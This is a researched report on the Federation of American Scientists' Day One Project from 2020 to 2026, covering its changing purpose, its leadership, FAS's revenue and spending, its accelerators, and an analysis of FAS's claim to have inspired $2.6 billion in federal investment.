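Politico wrote in its December article that the Day One Project was launched to recruit people for important science and technology posts in the executive branch. If that were right, the fellowships would have been the project's purpose from the start, and Schmidt's early support would look more like a plan to place people in government.

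The sources from 2020 describe a search for policy ideas, which was the purpose of both the launch and the open call. In mid-2021, after the first fellow had started, the Federation of American Scientists' website still gave the project's mission as finding "the best ideas" for the government's science and technology agenda. Michelson and Falk described it in similar terms that November.

Staffing was a smaller part of the work in 2020, limited mainly to the agency workshops and the search for key federal posts. Ford's grant that year also covered "related efforts to strengthen technical capacity in the public sector", but FAS did not begin recruiting and paying people until March 2021.

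Politico's description fits the project of late 2021 much better. By then the Hewlett Foundation was describing it as an effort to bring "top-quality science talent into senior positions in executive agencies". Politico probably mistook the project's later purpose for its original one.

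## From a project with its own name to a program across FAS, 2021 to 2026

In early 2021 the Day One Project still looked separate from FAS, even though it had begun there. Over the next three years, the project's founder took charge of FAS, other FAS departments took on much of the project's work, and the project's website became a page on the FAS website. FAS also grew much larger, only partly because of the project.

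### The founder takes over FAS

Ali Nouri left in January 2021 to join the Biden administration, and Correa became acting president of FAS while remaining director of the project. A note under Aftergood's March 2021 article lists Correa with both titles.

The board made Correa chief executive later in 2021. The available copy of the announcement has no date, but the Federation of American Scientists listed it on its news page between an item about a Senate hearing in late April and one from October 12. The post put him in charge of the budget, operations and communications, and of "shaping the organization's vision".

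On October 12, 2021, the Federation of American Scientists announced that Joshua Schoop would direct the project and also lead technology and innovation policy for all of FAS. Two newcomers took on related work. Erica Goldman, the director of science policy, would help steer the project's science policy work, and Sara Schapiro, the first director of education, workforce and talent, would help direct federal recruitment.

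Schoop held his FAS post until March 22, 2024, according to a note in the tax filings that ProPublica publishes. It is unclear who succeeded him as the project's director.

### Departments, website and archive

By 2022, FAS departments were running the project's accelerators, courses in which participants develop an idea into a memo. FAS credited its science policy team with two of them in that year's annual report. One was a seven-week course with the Institute for Progress on how institutions produce useful innovation, which led to ten memos. The social innovation team ran another, on science education, and Schoop's team took a group working on global development to Mexico City.

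The project also supplied FAS with staff. Grace Wickerson, for example, was an early-career researcher who wrote an accelerator memo on bias in medical devices. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, can be less accurate on darker skin. FAS held a forum on the problem in November 2022, and Wickerson had become its health equity policy manager by the time of the *FAS Annual Report 2023*. According to FAS, this work prompted the Veterans Health Administration to evaluate the roughly 50 types of oximeter it used.

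The project lost its separate website between June 30, 2021, and March 2024. By March 2024, dayoneproject.org was showing FAS's page for the project, *Changing Policy from a Noun to a Verb*, with a call for ideas on AI legislation due on March 29. FAS may have made the switch during its full rebrand in its 2023 financial year, but there is no direct evidence of this.

FAS hasn't said when it moved the memos into its own archive. It kept their original dates but sorted them under its current subjects, which don't include health, so the memo that proposed a health research agency is filed under "Climate & Environment". The archive lists reading times of only one or two minutes for the memos of December 2020 and early January 2021, compared with six to 14 minutes for memos from spring 2022, so FAS probably copied only the summaries of the earlier memos.

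The move also broke at least one link. The old address of a memo on advanced research agencies now leads to the project's general page instead of the memo.

### How FAS's finances changed

The project launched in the year to June 2020, when FAS's revenue reached $6.8 million, although $620,000 of that came from selling assets. ProPublica's copies of FAS's filings give its revenue for the years before and after.

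| Year to June | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Non-executive wages ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 28.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 10.1 |

Expenses are a better measure of FAS's size than revenue, because nonprofits generally record a multiyear grant as revenue when the donor promises it. Revenue therefore jumps and falls while spending rises steadily. FAS spent almost 17 times as much in 2024 as in 2019.

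Headcounts are harder to find. FAS reported 22 employees in its filing for the year to June 2021, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces nonprofit tax data. Intellispect, a similar site, lists 36 for June 2022. The wage bill covers earlier years but overstates growth in the office staff, because it includes some fellows who worked at federal agencies.

This growth strained FAS's bookkeeping. An independent audit of the year ending June 2024 found a material weakness in the organization's internal controls, a flaw that can make financial records unreliable.

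The filings also show that FAS's 2022 revenue was $28.9 million, not the $35 million cited in the Schmidt Futures dispute, so under its 30% limit one donor could have given at most about $8.7 million. The $35 million was probably the value of new grant commitments. In its 2023 annual report, FAS reported $51 million in new commitments, a 46% increase, which implies about $35 million the year before.

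### How much of the growth came from the project

FAS has not published the project's costs. In its filing for the year to June 2021, it listed the project under both science policy and technology, which together cost $3.7 million, about 80% of all program spending. Those two areas also covered organ donation, advice to Congress and immigration policy, so the project cost less than $3.7 million, perhaps much less. National security, which includes the nuclear research FAS was best known for, cost $861,000.

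After 2021, much of the money came from new sources. The Walton Family Foundation, which was not among the project's eight partners in 2021, was the largest donor between 2020 and 2024. It gave $18.4 million from 2022 onward, about a third of the grants that Grantable found. FAS also spent $7.2 million of federal money in 2025, up from $4.2 million the year before, according to a compilation of federal audits.

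In 2022 donors restricted 99.83% of FAS's funding to specific projects, so they were not simply rewarding FAS for the success of the memos. The Talent Hub, which began through the project, is more clearly linked to FAS's growth. In 2023 it secured an agreement to place 35 fellows at the Department of Agriculture over five years. Correa also led the fundraising as chief executive. The project probably contributed more to the growth through him and the Talent Hub than through grants for memos, but the available figures are not enough to measure its contribution.

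FAS described the project as one of its own programs and reported no related organizations, but its tax filings also list payments to a company called Day One Project LLC. FAS paid the company $247,000 as a program consultant, according to Siviq, and a further $113,462 in the next year's filing, according to Intellispect. FAS also paid $180,000 to Schoop Consulting LLC, presumably Joshua Schoop's company, so some of the project's team seem to have worked as contractors. Day One Project LLC was probably a contractor's company too, although the filings do not name its owner.

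### Accelerators, memos and Day One 2025

Correa wrote that by March 2024 the project had run 18 accelerators with 183 participants since its first batch of memos. The accelerators had produced 132 more memos and recommendations, about seven each.

FAS's totals are slightly inconsistent. It claimed more than 200 memos in its 2022 annual report and another 47 in the next one, for a total of at least 247. Correa's 132 and the original 100 add up to 232, possibly because the accelerator count leaves out memos that came through the open call.

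Correa gave these figures in announcing Day One 2025, a new call for proposals ahead of the November 2024 election. In 2020 people could submit ideas on almost any subject in science and technology. This time FAS named four priorities:

- government capacity, such as hiring and spending rules
- emerging technologies and global risk, including AI and nuclear conflict
- innovation and competitiveness
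- energy and the environment.

FAS already had staff working on most of these subjects. Wickerson co-wrote a memo that Correa held up as a model, on using AI to reduce disparities in maternal health.

In a newsletter published the day before the election, EntreWorks (2024) welcomed Day One 2025 as part of a fading tradition of detailed policy guides for new administrations. FAS was still adding memos on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. That day's memo called for research into authenticating digital content so that people could tell real images and recordings from fakes.

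FAS later advertised the "200+ ideas of Day One 2025". It is unclear how many were new, because Correa had pointed to older memos already in the library. FAS's current project page does not mention any ideas that the Trump administration adopted.

### The claim of $2.6 billion

From at least spring 2024 into 2025, FAS claimed on the project's page that it and its contributors had "inspired over $2.6 billion in federal investment", along with eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. It did not list the investments or explain how it decided that a memo had inspired one.

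Most of the money is probably the budget of ARPA-H, the health research agency, which Correa put at more than $2.5 billion. If FAS counted all of that, everything else the project inspired came to around $100 million.

In its 2023 annual report, FAS also linked the project's authors to $500 million for regional technology hubs, $30 million for education research and $3.2 million for a transportation research agency. Adding these to ARPA-H's budget gives more than $3 billion, so FAS must have left the hubs out of its total or counted only part of ARPA-H's budget.

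Even a complete list would not show that the memos caused the spending. The ARPA-H memo came from people who had already supported the Suzanne Wright Foundation's campaign for such an agency. *Building an ARPA-H to Advance Medicine and Health* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) traces the idea to Robert Cook-Deegan, who had argued in the same magazine some 25 years earlier that the National Institutes of Health needed something like DARPA. Biden promoted such an agency in a campaign speech in August 2019, before the project launched.

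FAS's claims about the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 have a similar problem. In its 2022 annual report, FAS wrote that more than a dozen memos "became law" through the act, but it described the individual measures more cautiously. It said a national data service, for instance, answered "calls made by many", including two of the project's contributors. Several of the measures also only authorized programs, and Congress has to appropriate the money for those separately.

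A fair reading is that the project supported policies that later received more than $2.6 billion. FAS has since dropped the figure. In the late 2026 version of the page, *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, it says only that many of the ideas have become policy. It has also removed the mistaken reference to a January 2020 inauguration.

### MetroLab, a real acquisition

In June 2025, FAS took over MetroLab Network, which connects local governments with universities and had operated on its own for about a decade. The Day One Project has no comparable date of joining FAS, and its changes after 2021 were internal, to its staff, website and place in the organization.

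The Federation of American Scientists at first listed MetroLab by name among the issues on its website. The 2026 menu instead lists "State & Local Innovation", which probably now covers MetroLab's work. The Day One Project kept its name but lost its own menu heading, and now appears under "Work With Us", beside the Talent Hub and fiscal sponsorship.

### The project and the FAS board in 2026

The Day One Project is now mainly a way for outsiders to write for FAS. Its open call runs all year, but FAS reviews submissions less often than it used to. In spring 2024 it reviewed them weekly. *Democratizing the policymaking process*, an early 2025 version of the project's page, lists reviews every two weeks, and since later that year they have been monthly. Authors whose ideas FAS accepts usually spend a few hours a week on a memo for four to 12 weeks.

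At the federal level, the call now gives priority to the research system, including how to fund science faster and how to check its results. FAS also runs short "sprints" on single topics, one of which produced ten memos on trust and fairness in AI. The original plan was to advise one incoming president, but many recent memos are for states. Several concern Colorado, including one on data centers and another on its shortage of doctors. FAS also published a memo urging state leaders to examine whether an AI system is appropriate before working out how to introduce it.

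The idea behind the project has spread through FAS. The project teaches how to turn an idea into policy, which FAS calls "policy entrepreneurship." In a profile for Charity Navigator, FAS named this as one of its three core activities for the year to June 2024, alongside recruiting talent and working with agencies.

On March 30, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced that Kumar Garg, who spoke at the project's launch, had joined its board for a three-year term. The board had elected him the previous September. Garg was a Schmidt Futures executive when it was funding the project, but FAS's announcement mentions only his work at the White House and his current post as president of Renaissance Philanthropy.

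Garg's seat gives a former executive of an early funder a say in overseeing Correa and FAS as a whole. It is evidence of a lasting professional tie, but Garg took it more than three years after the dispute over the fellows, and it does not show that Schmidt Futures controlled their selection.

The same announcement named a second new member, Matt Lira, who had advised the Republican House leaders Eric Cantor and Kevin McCarthy and worked in the White House during Trump's first term.
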